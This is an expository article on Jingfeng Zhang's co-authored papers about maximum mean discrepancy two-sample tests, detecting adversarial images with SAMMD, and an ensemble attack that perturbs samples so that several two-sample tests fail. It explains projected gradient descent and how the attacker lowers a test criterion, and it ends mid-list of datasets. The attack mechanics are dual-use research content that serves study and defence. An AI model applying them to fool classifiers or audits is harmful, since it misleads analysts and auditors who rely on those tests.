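# Jingfeng Zhang's work on two-sample tests and adversarial attacks

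## Two-sample tests, maximum mean discrepancy and adversarial data

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. A biologist might use one to check whether tissue measurements from two laboratories can be analysed together, and a physicist might use one to compare particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons with those that do not. Older tests such as the t-test assume a particular shape for the distributions, or work only with a handful of variables. Kernel tests, developed since the mid-2000s, do not assume a shape and can handle data as complicated as photographs.

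Jingfeng Zhang co-wrote two papers on two-sample tests and adversarial attacks, both published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Gao, Liu and colleagues asked whether a two-sample test can detect adversarial data, meaning inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Earlier attempts had failed, so they proposed a new test, SAMMD. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues built an "ensemble attack" that fools several two-sample tests at once.

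Zhang is joint first author of both papers, with Ruize Gao and Feng Liu in 2021 and with Xilie Xu in 2022. Zhang is also the corresponding author of the 2022 paper, while three other people have that role on the 2021 paper. Both papers give Zhang's affiliation as the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project in Japan. According to Zhang's web page, Zhang worked there from 2021 to 2023, after a doctorate at the National University of Singapore, and is now a lecturer at the University of Auckland. Most of the other publications on that page concern the robustness of neural networks to attack. The statistical methods in the two papers came largely from other work, in particular from a kernel that Feng Liu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020). Liu is also an author of the 2022 paper.

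### What a test decides

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the two distributions, P and Q, are the same. The analyst picks a significance level α and computes a number (the test statistic) that tends to be large when the samples differ. The analyst then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

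A test can make two kinds of error. The first, called a type I error, is to reject when the distributions are the same, and α is the rate of these errors that the analyst will accept. Both of Zhang's papers set α at 0.05. The second is to fail to reject when the distributions differ. Test power is the probability of avoiding this second error, so a test with a power of 0.9 against a particular Q detects the difference nine times out of ten. Power means little without the type I error rate, since a test that always rejects has a power of 1 and is useless.

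Failing to reject the null hypothesis also does not show that the two samples come from the same distribution. The samples may be too small, or the statistic may not detect the way in which they differ. Gao and colleagues write that a p-value above α means that the two samples come from the same distribution, which is common shorthand but too strong. Much of what follows is about statistics that fail to detect certain differences.

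### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which with a bandwidth of 1 is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2).

Identical points score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth sets how fast it falls.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these scores for pairs of points into a distance between distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, whose *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) is the standard reference, define it as the largest gap that any function in a certain family of smooth functions can show between its average under P and its average under Q, which is where the name comes from. For a kernel, the square of that gap has a simple form:

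MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over all such draws. Squared MMD is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and squared MMD is zero. For many kernels, including the Gaussian, it is zero only if P and Q are the same. Statisticians call such kernels characteristic. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance.

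Nobody has the distributions themselves, only samples. With n points from each, x_1 to x_n and y_1 to y_n, the usual estimator is the average of

H_ij = k(x_i, x_j) − k(x_i, y_j) + k(y_i, y_j) − k(x_j, y_i)

over all pairs in which i and j differ. Suppose x_i = 0, x_j = 0.5, y_i = 1 and y_j = 2. The similarities within the samples are 0.882 and 0.607, the similarities across them are 0.135 and 0.882, and H_ij comes to 0.471. Leaving out the pairs with i = j makes the estimator unbiased, so it is right on average. It also means that the estimate can fall below zero, although the true squared MMD never does.

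For two normal distributions one can do the whole sum by hand. Let P be N(0, 1) and Q be N(μ, 1), two bell curves of the same width whose centres lie μ apart, and keep the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The difference between two independent draws from the same curve is normal with variance 2, and the average of the kernel over such differences is 1/√3, or 0.577. Across the curves the difference has the same variance but is centred on μ, which multiplies the average by exp(−μ²/6). So

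MMD² = (2/√3)(1 − exp(−μ²/6)).

This is a special case of the formula in *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (2020), which covers any number of dimensions and any covariance. At μ = 1, the similarity between the two curves is 0.489, so squared MMD is 0.577 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.489, or about 0.177. Squared MMD rises to 0.562 at μ = 2 and never exceeds 1.155, however far apart the curves are.

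An estimate of 0.177 can't be called large or small on its own. Multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies squared MMD by the same constant (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*, 2026), so a larger value may reflect only a change of units. To interpret the estimate, the analyst needs to know how large it would get by chance if P and Q were the same.

### The permutation test

That chance distribution depends on P, which is unknown, and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) calls it intractable. The common way round is to let the data supply it:

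1. Compute the estimate of squared MMD on the two real samples.
2. Pool all the points, shuffle them, and deal them out again into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the estimate on the shuffled sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually between 100 and 1,000.
5. With α at 0.05, reject the null hypothesis if the real estimate exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

Shuffling works because, under the null hypothesis, all the points come from one distribution. Every assignment of the labels "first sample" and "second sample" is then equally likely, and the real estimate has the same distribution as the shuffled ones. If P and Q differ, shuffling removes the difference by mixing the samples, so the real estimate stands out. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) stresses that this controls false alarms at any sample size, whereas formulas that approximate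 the chance distribution need large samples. The drawback is computing time, since 200 shuffles require computing the statistic 201 times, as *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes.

The argument assumes that the points are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, as independent draws from one distribution are. Adversarial data can violate this assumption. If an attacker makes four altered copies of the same photograph, the copies are not independent, and the permutation test can raise too many false alarms. For such data, both of Zhang's papers use a different resampling method, the wild bootstrap.

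### The test criterion

The permutation test controls the rate of false alarms for any kernel, but it does not guarantee high power. To measure power by simulation, one chooses a P and a Q that differ, runs the test on many fresh pairs of samples and counts the share of rejections. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues did this in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) for two Gaussians whose centres lie 1 apart along a single coordinate, which is very close to the example above. They then added coordinates in which the two distributions do not differ, and power fell as the dimension rose, for every bandwidth they tried. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the kernel for images should be chosen with some care.

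Sutherland, Tung and colleagues worked out how to make that choice in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016). When P and Q differ and n is large, the estimate of squared MMD is approximately normal. Its centre is the true value and its standard deviation is σ/√n, where

σ² = 4(E(H_12 H_13) − (E H_12)²).

The test rejects when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, which the permutations supply. Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and the probability of rejection becomes

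power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a given kernel, MMD² and σ are constants and r settles down to one. So the first term grows like √n while the second shrinks like 1/√n, and in large samples the kernel with the highest power is, near enough, the one with the largest ratio

J = MMD²/σ.

This ratio, with estimates in place of the unknown true values, is the test criterion.

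In the Gaussian example with μ = 1, σ is 0.528, J is 0.336, and the threshold for α = 0.05 is roughly 1.5. With 25 points in each sample, the two terms are 1.68 and 0.57, which gives a power of about 0.87. With 100 points, they are 3.36 and 0.28, and the test almost always detects the difference. The second term is substantial at 25 points, and Sutherland and colleagues recommend considering both terms when the samples are small relative to the size of the difference.

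The kernel is chosen by the ratio of MMD to σ rather than by MMD alone, because multiplying a kernel by a large enough constant can make the MMD arbitrarily large without changing the test's decisions. This scaling doesn't change the ratio, since σ grows by the same factor. The ratio also penalises kernels that produce a large but erratic estimate.

Tuning a kernel to separate two particular samples will produce an apparent difference between them even if both come from the same distribution. Shuffling the samples afterwards does not correct this unless one also retunes the kernel for every shuffle. The remedy is to tune the kernel on one part of the data, then run the permutation test with that kernel on the rest. This leaves less data for the test but keeps the type I error at the intended level.

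### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every region of space alike. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset, Blob, in which P and Q each consist of nine clusters in the same nine places. P's clusters are round, while Q's are each stretched differently, so no single bandwidth suits all nine. A better kernel would change its behaviour from place to place, but nobody can write one by hand for photographs.

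Their deep kernel gets the flexibility from a neural network. Its formula is

k(x, y) = ((1 − γ) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + γ) · q(x, y).

The network φ turns each data point into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel that compares the features, and q is a Gaussian kernel that compares the raw data. The mixing weight γ lies between 0 and 1. (Liu and colleagues write it as ε, which has another meaning in the literature on attacks; the 2022 paper switched to γ.) If training goes badly and φ gives every point the same features, κ is always 1 and the formula reduces to q, an ordinary Gaussian kernel. If φ gives two points very different features, κ is nearly 0 and the formula reduces to about γ · q, which is small but not zero. The kernel stays characteristic in both cases, so a failed network weakens the test but doesn't make any difference between the distributions permanently undetectable.

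Gradient ascent on the estimated test criterion jointly optimises the network's weights, both bandwidths and γ. Liu and colleagues proved that the kernel with the best estimated criterion converges to the one with the best true criterion as the training sample grows, provided that a unique best kernel exists and the optimiser finds it.

The deep kernel improved test power, but much more on some datasets than on others. Liu and colleagues compared test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect an equivalent set. The deep kernel rejected the null hypothesis in 74 per cent of runs, against 32 per cent for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth. On particle-physics data with 3,000 samples, the figures were 40 and 38 per cent. The training objective also mattered. Across four datasets, deep kernels trained to maximise the criterion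 had an average power of 0.761, compared with 0.646 when the same kernels were trained to maximise MMD alone and 0.597 when they were trained as classifiers.

One can also take φ from a network trained for another task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can work quite well, but it depends entirely on whether those features happen to capture the difference between P and Q. SAMMD uses features from an image classifier, so it also depends on this.

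### Adversarial data and projected gradient descent

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label. An attacker looks for a grid that a person could hardly tell from the original but that the classifier labels wrongly. Both of Zhang's papers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any one value in the grid may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, lets a pixel at 0.500 move between about 0.469 and 0.531. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and an attacker will normally change nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues define the adversarial version of an image as the one within the budget that maximizes the classifier's loss, which measures its error on the true label. They use budgets from 6/255 to 20/255.

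Finding that highest point exactly is impractical, so attackers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it. The "projection" moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the edge of its permitted range. The attacker then repeats the process from the new image, often for dozens of rounds. Despite the name, the steps go up the gradient when the aim is to raise the loss. Gao and colleagues also use the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single step.

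This procedure needs only a number that depends smoothly on the data, so the target need not be a classifier. Xu and colleagues replace the loss with the test criterion and take steps that lower it, because by the power formula a test with a lower criterion more often misses a real difference. The attacker alters only one of the two samples, with the same limit on the change to every coordinate of every point. Because H_ij compares points in pairs, the best change to any one image now depends on all the others in both samples.

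## The 2021 paper: a kernel test that detects adversarial images

The idea of detecting adversarial data with MMD comes from Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial inputs cannot follow the same distribution as a classifier's training data, because the classifier would then label them correctly. A two-sample test should therefore detect adversarial inputs if it is given enough of them. To find out how many are enough, they ran the test with a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), Android apps and medical data. They counted an attack as detected at a given sample size only if the test rejected in all 200 runs, and 50 adversarial inputs were usually enough.

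Some of these attacks were crude. For the digits, the fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.275 (about 70/255), more than three times the largest budget in the 2021 paper. An attack that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even with 500 images.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried the same kind of test on a stronger attack of their own, which searches for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong label. Although they made no attempt to evade the test, it failed to reject the null hypothesis with 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need "significant modification" before they could detect adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that attacks of this kind defeat their approach.

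### Three explanations for the failure

Gao and colleagues repeated the Gaussian test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and it failed for them too. They blamed how earlier researchers had used MMD rather than concluding that adversarial and natural images share a distribution. They gave three reasons.

One reason is the Gaussian kernel, which needs very many images to detect a difference confined to one region of the data. Another is that nobody had tuned the kernel's bandwidth. Tuning alone helped a lot, and a deep kernel also did much better than the untuned Gaussian. The last reason is dependence between images, which can arise from repeated copies of one photograph or when an attacker alters the photographs that the classifier learned from.

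Only the kernel and the bandwidth can explain why Carlini and Wagner's test did not reject, because dependence makes a permutation test reject too often. Gao and colleagues say that a poor kernel lowers the detection rate, while dependence makes the test invalid.

### How SAMMD works

SAMMD, short for semantic-aware MMD, compares images mainly through the features that a classifier computes from them. Gao and colleagues take a classifier trained on natural images, such as ResNet-18, and use the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features. The final layer turns these features into a label, so two photographs of dogs usually have similar features. On a two-dimensional plot of the features, natural images formed clear clusters by class and adversarial images did not. Gao and colleagues also measured the MMD between natural and adversarial images at five layers of the network and found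 that it was largest at the second-to-last layer.

These features are a good place to look because an attack has to change them considerably to change the label, even if it changes the pixels very little.

SAMMD puts these features into the 2020 deep kernel, in place of features from a network trained for the test. Suppose a photograph and its adversarial copy have a pixel similarity of 0.95 but a feature similarity of 0.2, and the mixing weight γ is 0.1. The pair scores 0.95 under an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the pixels, but (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.27, under SAMMD's kernel.

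The test then runs as follows:

1. Split both the clean set and the suspect set into a training part and a testing part.
2. On the training parts, adjust γ and the two bandwidths to raise the test criterion. The classifier itself stays fixed.
3. On the testing parts, estimate squared MMD with the tuned kernel.
4. Find the rejection threshold with the wild bootstrap, and reject if the estimate exceeds it.

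Step 2 tunes only three numbers, whereas the original deep kernel requires training a whole network. In a timing comparison, SAMMD took about 12.5 seconds and the deep kernel 47. The defender can tune the kernel on some of the suspect images without knowing whether they are adversarial. If they are clean, there is no real difference for the kernel to learn, and testing on separate images guards against a spurious one.

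### The wild bootstrap and dependence

The wild bootstrap estimates how large the statistic would get by chance. It leaves the data points in place, because shuffling them one at a time, as a permutation test does, destroys any dependence between them. In each of many rounds, it gives every point a random weight, multiplies each H_ij by the weights for i and j, and recomputes the statistic. The weights average zero, so they cancel any consistent difference between the samples but preserve the size of the random fluctuations.

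To allow for dependence, the weights of neighbouring points must move together. Gao and colleagues generate them by the rule

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · z_t,

where z_t is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring weights then have a correlation of e^(−1/l). At l = 20 this is 0.95, so long runs of weights rise and fall together.

They tried eight values of l between 0.1 and 20 and chose 0.2, which gave the false-alarm rate on natural images closest to 0.05. At that value, the correlation between neighbouring weights is e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, so the bootstrap treats the images as almost independent. This isn't surprising, since the natural images they used to choose l were independent. The method also needs dependent images to be next to each other in the sequence, but a randomly drawn set of photographs has no natural order.

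Gao and colleagues measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel statistic whose true value is zero for independent variables. They drew two separate subsets of 500 images, computed the score, and averaged it over 100 repetitions. In units of 10⁻⁵, natural images scored 2.19. Images made by applying the fast gradient sign method to the classifier's own training data scored 2.24 at a budget of 8/255 and 2.48 at 20/255. A set with four adversarial versions of each test photograph scored 2.23 and 2.50 at the same budgets.

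These rises are small, and dependence may not have caused them. Natural images score 2.19 rather than zero because the estimate includes each image's similarity to itself. That baseline rises whenever the images in a set become less alike, and any added noise makes them less alike, whether or not it is dependent. Noise of size ε should increase the squared distances between images roughly in proportion to ε². For the fast gradient sign images, the score rose by 0.046 at 8/255 and by 0.286 at 20/255. The ratio of these rises is 6.2, close to the 6.25 that (20/8)² would predict. The scores could therefore reflect only the size of the perturbation.

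Better evidence comes from comparing dependent adversarial images with one another. In that experiment, a tuned Gaussian test rejected too often, and the wild bootstrap brought the rejection rate back to normal. If l was also 0.2 there, correlated weights can hardly explain the improvement.

The dependence argument also has a more basic problem. A false alarm here means rejecting when the suspect images are clean. Gao and colleagues define a clean set as independent draws from the natural distribution, and the ordinary permutation test already controls false alarms for such draws. If the set is adversarial, rejecting is correct whether or not the images are dependent. Correcting for dependence would matter to someone comparing two adversarial sets, but probably not to someone screening for adversarial data.

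### The experiments

Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection with more varied pictures. The six attacks were:

- the fast gradient sign method
- the basic iterative method, which repeats it in small steps
- projected gradient descent
- a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that stays within a perturbation budget
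- AutoAttack, which combines several attacks
- Square, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs

For each result, they trained the kernel on 500 images of each kind and tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining images, usually with 500 images each. They repeated the whole process 20 times.

SAMMD had the highest power against all six attacks at 8/255, and it remained the most powerful at budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. It beat the untuned and tuned Gaussian tests and the deep kernel, among others. All the attacks were easier to detect on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the results cover only projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, SAMMD was again the best.

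SAMMD's false-alarm rate was 0.053 on SVHN and 0.049 on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 0.05. Gao and colleagues chose l to bring the rate near 0.05, so these results are not fully independent confirmation. SAMMD still did better than two rival tests they built from features popular in other adversarial detectors. Those tests had far too many false alarms on natural images, and the comparison of power leaves them out.

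The features seem to account for most of SAMMD's advantage. When Gao and colleagues added the wild bootstrap to the tuned Gaussian test and to the deep kernel, SAMMD still did better than both. It also worked when the attacker used one classifier and the defender took features from another. They tried this in both directions with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and explained that adversarial images tend to fool several classifiers at once. But this is a fairly easy version of the problem, because the two classifiers are different sizes of the same network design and were trained on the same photographs.

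A more serious qualification is that the kernel learns from 500 images produced by the same attack it must then detect. This is legitimate, because the procedure takes them from the suspect set, but the reported sample sizes do not include them. Some experiments used test sets of only 10 images, and the appendix mentions no smaller training set for these. A defender who had received only 10 suspect images in total could not have tuned the kernel this way. The requirement is easier to meet in the use Gao and colleagues have in mind, where a company buys a large labelled dataset and wants to check that a competitor has not tampered with it.

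The reply to Carlini and Wagner is also incomplete. The 2021 experiments limit the change to each pixel, whereas Carlini and Wagner minimised the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) between the original and adversarial images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, their adversarial images lay 0.169 from the originals on average. With a limit of 6/255, the fast gradient sign method changes nearly all 3,072 values in an image by 0.0235, which gives a distance of about 1.3, nearly eight times as large. Gao and colleagues showed that SAMMD detects attacks that the Gaussian test misses, but they did not test SAMMD against Carlini and Wagner's original attack.

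### Detection since 2021

When a test flags a whole set of images, discarding the set wastes any clean images in it. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, ICML 2025) offers an alternative, *DDAD*. The first author is Jiacheng Zhang, and Jingfeng Zhang is a co-author. DDAD tunes SAMMD's kernel and then uses the resulting MMD for two purposes.

The first task is to train a denoiser, a network that takes in an adversarial image and returns a cleaned one. Training lowers both the MMD between cleaned and natural images and the classifier's error on the cleaned images. The motivation is a proof that, in a simplified setting, the error on adversarial data exceeds the error on clean data by at most the distance between the two distributions. The proof uses a distance other than MMD, so it does not guarantee that the denoiser works.

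The MMD is also used for detection. If the MMD between an incoming batch and a clean reference set is below a fixed threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise it goes through the denoiser first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 78.6 per cent on clean images and 53.9 per cent on attacked ones. The strongest earlier image-cleaning method in the comparison reached 70.7 and 42.2 per cent. Performance became stable only with batches of about 100 images. When adversarial images made up a small share of a mixed batch, the test could also treat the whole batch as clean and send them to the classifier without denoising.

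Such batch sizes are a problem for anyone monitoring a live system. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), including Feng Liu, measured how quickly MMD on classifier features loses power as batches shrink. MMD detected 91 per cent of adversarial batches with 100 images, 78 per cent with 50 and 59 per cent with 20.

Their explanation is that MMD mostly responds to a shift in the average position of the features, while attacks also change how the features spread out. This can only apply to limited data, since MMD with a characteristic kernel detects any difference given enough data. But data is limited in practice, and they propose two statistics for that case.

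The variance discrepancy compares the spread of the features in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between the features of two different images in it. The statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.6 among clean images and 0.7 among suspect ones, V is 0.4 and 0.3, and the statistic is 0.01. The statistic ignores where the features are centred, so it would miss an attack that shifted them all without changing their spread.

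The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy is based on how stable each image's features are under noise. Zhou and colleagues add faint random noise to an image 200 times and record in a covariance matrix how much each feature changes and which ones change together. Adversarial images tend to lie near the boundary between two labels, so their features should respond differently to noise. The statistic is the squared MMD between the matrices from the clean set and those from the suspect set.

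USAD combines the two statistics, weighting them by how they vary on clean data. It needs no training on the suspect images and sets its threshold with an ordinary permutation test. Against projected gradient descent at 4/255, with 10 suspect images, USAD had a power of 1.000 and SAMMD 0.292. The variance discrepancy accounted for all of USAD's power here, with 1.000 by itself against 0.486 for the covariance statistic. USAD also did better against attacks that limit Euclidean distance, which are closer to Carlini and Wagner's. SAMMD was noticeably weaker at distances of 0.19 to 0.41 with 50 images.

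The advantage is largest when most of the batch is clean. The table gives the share of 50-image batches rejected, with the same attack at 4/255.

| Clean images in the batch | SAMMD | Variance discrepancy | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.620 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.344 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 80% | 0.052 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 100% (false alarms) | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

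When 80 per cent of the images are clean, SAMMD does no better than chance, and the variance discrepancy alone beats the combined test by a wide margin. With one adversarial image in ten and a perturbation budget of 8/255, USAD's power rose from 0.650 for batches of 50 to 0.961 for batches of 1,000, but with one in a hundred it stayed below 0.1 at every batch size. If the adversarial share halves, the test needs roughly four times as much data to keep the same power, and larger suspect batches eventually stop helping unless the clean reference set grows as well.

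Zhou and colleagues also warn that a harmless change in the incoming images can set off a two-sample test, because it detects differences rather than attacks specifically. They tested this on CIFAR-10.1, the near-equivalent of CIFAR-10. The variance discrepancy flagged 9.75 per cent of its batches as adversarial and the covariance statistic flagged 7.77 per cent, instead of the intended 5. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1 per cent of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, detection of projected gradient descent at 4/255 stayed above 99 per cent.

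That is encouraging, but it requires examples of the harmless change in advance, and CIFAR-10.1 is a very mild change. A new camera or a change of season would probably alter the images much more. The deep kernel of 2020 still usually distinguished CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10, so a test with more power against differences in general could easily raise more unwanted alarms.

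## The 2022 paper: small changes that make two-sample tests fail

The 2021 paper used a two-sample test to detect attacks on a classifier. In the 2022 paper, the attack targets the test itself. An analyst has samples from two distributions, P and Q, that differ. An attacker slightly alters the sample from Q so that the test fails to reject the null hypothesis.

A fairness audit gives an organisation a reason to try to fool a two-sample test. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), an organisation doctors a sample of its data to look fair, and an auditor runs statistical tests to check that the sample matches the real distribution. Adding two MMD tests to five others barely changed how much fairer a doctored sample could look without being caught.

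### The attacker

Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who acts after the analyst has trained the kernel. The attacker can change only the second of the two samples being tested, and only within the budget ε. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the test, including the kernel's trained parameters. A "gray-box" attacker knows the formula but not the parameters or the training data, and a "black-box" attacker can only submit pairs of samples and see the decisions. The experiments cover white-box and gray-box attacks.

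Statisticians have more often studied an attacker who replaces a few points with arbitrary values. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, built tests that keep their type I error rate when up to r of the n points are corrupt. These tests don't help against Xu's attacker, who moves every point, because a test that tolerates corruption of all n points never rejects the null hypothesis.

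In the Gaussian example, P is N(0, 1), Q is N(1, 1), and squared MMD is 0.177. If the attacker moves every point of the second sample 0.5 towards P, squared MMD falls to 0.047. By the power formula, power then drops from about 0.87 to 0.4 with 25 points in each sample, and from nearly 1 to about 0.87 with 100. If the attacker can move every point by 1, the second sample becomes a sample from P. Squared MMD is then zero, and no test can reject more often than its false-alarm rate, however much data there is.

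*Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) has a similar result for a single sample from a known normal distribution. The attacker may move a point by a fixed distance in either direction, and chooses the moves with a random rule that leaves the normal distribution unchanged. If the attacker may move enough points, the altered sample consists of independent normal draws, just like the original, so the defender cannot detect the attack.

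### The ensemble attack

For most pairs of distributions, the attacker can't work out the best movement by hand. Xu and colleagues find it by projected gradient descent on the estimated test criterion, Ĵ. At each step, every point y_i in the second sample changes to

Π(y_i − ρ · sign(∇Ĵ)).

Here ρ is the step size, Π keeps each coordinate within the budget, and the minus sign makes the criterion fall. The attack takes 50 steps and keeps the best sample it finds. It starts with ρ equal to the whole budget and halves ρ when progress stalls, for example when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have lowered the criterion.

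Moving points individually is more flexible than shifting a whole distribution, because the attacker can fit each point's movement to the particular sample the analyst drew.

An analyst could respond by running several different tests, since a sample that fools one may not fool another. The ensemble attack therefore minimises a weighted sum of criteria,

w_1 Ĵ_1 + w_2 Ĵ_2 + … + w_6 Ĵ_6,

where the weights add up to 1. The six tests are:

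- **MMD-D**, the MMD test with a deep kernel
- **MMD-G**, the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel and a tuned bandwidth
- **C2ST-S**, which trains a classifier to tell P from Q and counts how often it is right on new points
- **C2ST-L**, which uses the same kind of classifier but compares its average scores on the two samples
- **ME** (mean embedding), which compares the samples' average kernel similarity to a few chosen points
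- **SCF** (smoothed characteristic function), which compares the samples at a few chosen frequencies, after a Fourier transform

The count of correct answers in C2ST-S changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it directly. Xu and colleagues rewrite both classifier tests as MMD tests with special kernels and adjust the kernel for C2ST-S to make it differentiable. But the adjusted formula still contains f(x)/|f(x)|, where f(x) is the classifier's output. That ratio is the sign of f(x), and its slope is zero except at f(x) = 0, where it is undefined, so the formula as printed gives the attacker no useful gradient. This may not matter much in the ensemble attack, since an attack that lowers C2ST-L's criterion is likely to hurt C2ST-S as well.

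The weights need tuning by hand for each dataset. Xu and colleagues raised the weight of whichever test was hardest to attack, giving C2ST-L a weight of 20/29 on one dataset and ME a weight of 60/109 on another.

### The theory and an error in it

Xu and colleagues support the attack with two theoretical results. Proposition 1 limits how much the attack can change the estimate of squared MMD. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every kernel in the family at once, the change is at most

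(8L₂ε√d / √n) · √(2 log(2/δ) + 2κ log(4R√n)) + 8L₁/√n.

Here n is the number of test points in each sample, d is the number of coordinates, κ is the number of adjustable kernel parameters, and R limits their size. L₂ limits how fast the kernel's value can change with the data, and L₁ limits how fast it can change with the parameters. Xu and colleagues interpret the proposition as a guarantee that the attack is invisible.

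Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the power of the test under attack:

power ≥ Φ[√n · (J* − A − B) − C₃√(log(1/α))],

where

A = C₁√(log(√m/δ)) / √m and B = C₂L₂ε√d · √(log(√n/δ)) / √n.

J* is the best true criterion any kernel in the family achieves without an attack, m is the number of training points, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. A is the reduction caused by training the kernel on limited data, and B is the reduction caused by the attack. A larger budget increases B and so lowers the guaranteed power.

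The bound in Proposition 1 must fail once n is large enough. The following argument for this is not from the paper or any other publication. Let P be N(0, 1) and Q be N(ε, 1), and let the attacker subtract ε from every point of the second sample. This is the largest shift allowed, and it gives both samples the same distribution at every sample size. In large samples, the estimate of squared MMD therefore falls by about (2/√3)(1 − exp(−ε²/6)), which does not depend on n, while the bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

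The bound fails at fairly ordinary sample sizes. With ε = 1 and a single Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, L₂ is 0.607 and the terms for the kernel's parameters disappear. For δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 13.2/√n. With 10,000 points it is 0.13, but the estimate falls by about 0.18.

Theorem 2 fails on the same example. For a fixed ε, √n · B grows only like the square root of log n, while √n · J* grows like √n. With enough training data and a large enough test sample, the theorem therefore guarantees a power close to 1 under attack, but the true power in the example stays at 0.05.

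The proof mistakenly drops the average change in the estimate. It splits the change into an average and random fluctuations around it, then bounds only the fluctuations, which shrink as n grows. It drops the average change because this tends to zero as ε tends to zero. But ε, the attacker's budget, is fixed, so the average change can be substantial at every sample size.

Another gap in the proof is that it assumes replacing one data point would not affect the attacker's changes to the others. This is false for the ensemble attack, because the best change to each point depends on all the other points.

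A simpler bound from the same proof still holds. Each H_ij in the estimate changes by at most 4L₂ε√d, so their average does too. This bound holds with certainty at every sample size, but it is very loose. In the example with ε = 1, it allows a change of 2.4. Using it in Theorem 2 would make the attack's effect B a constant multiple of L₂ε√d, which no longer shrinks as n grows and can cancel J* completely. The corrected theorem would fit the paper's argument better than the printed one, since it no longer implies that a large enough sample makes the attack fail.

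Neither version proves that attacks reduce power, because a lower bound on power can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 while the actual power stays at 0.95. The case that these tests are vulnerable therefore depends on the experiments. Xu and colleagues nevertheless repeated their interpretation of both results on a conference poster, and the paper's entry in the proceedings lists no erratum.

### Results on five datasets

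In each dataset, P and Q differ:

- **Blob** is the nine-cluster toy dataset that Liu and colleagues used.
- **HDGM** has two overlapping Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions. In Q, the first two coordinates are correlated within each cluster.
- **Higgs** compares four measurements from particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons.
- **MNIST** compares real handwritten digits with digits from a generative network.
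- **CIFAR-10** compares photographs of cats with photographs of dogs.

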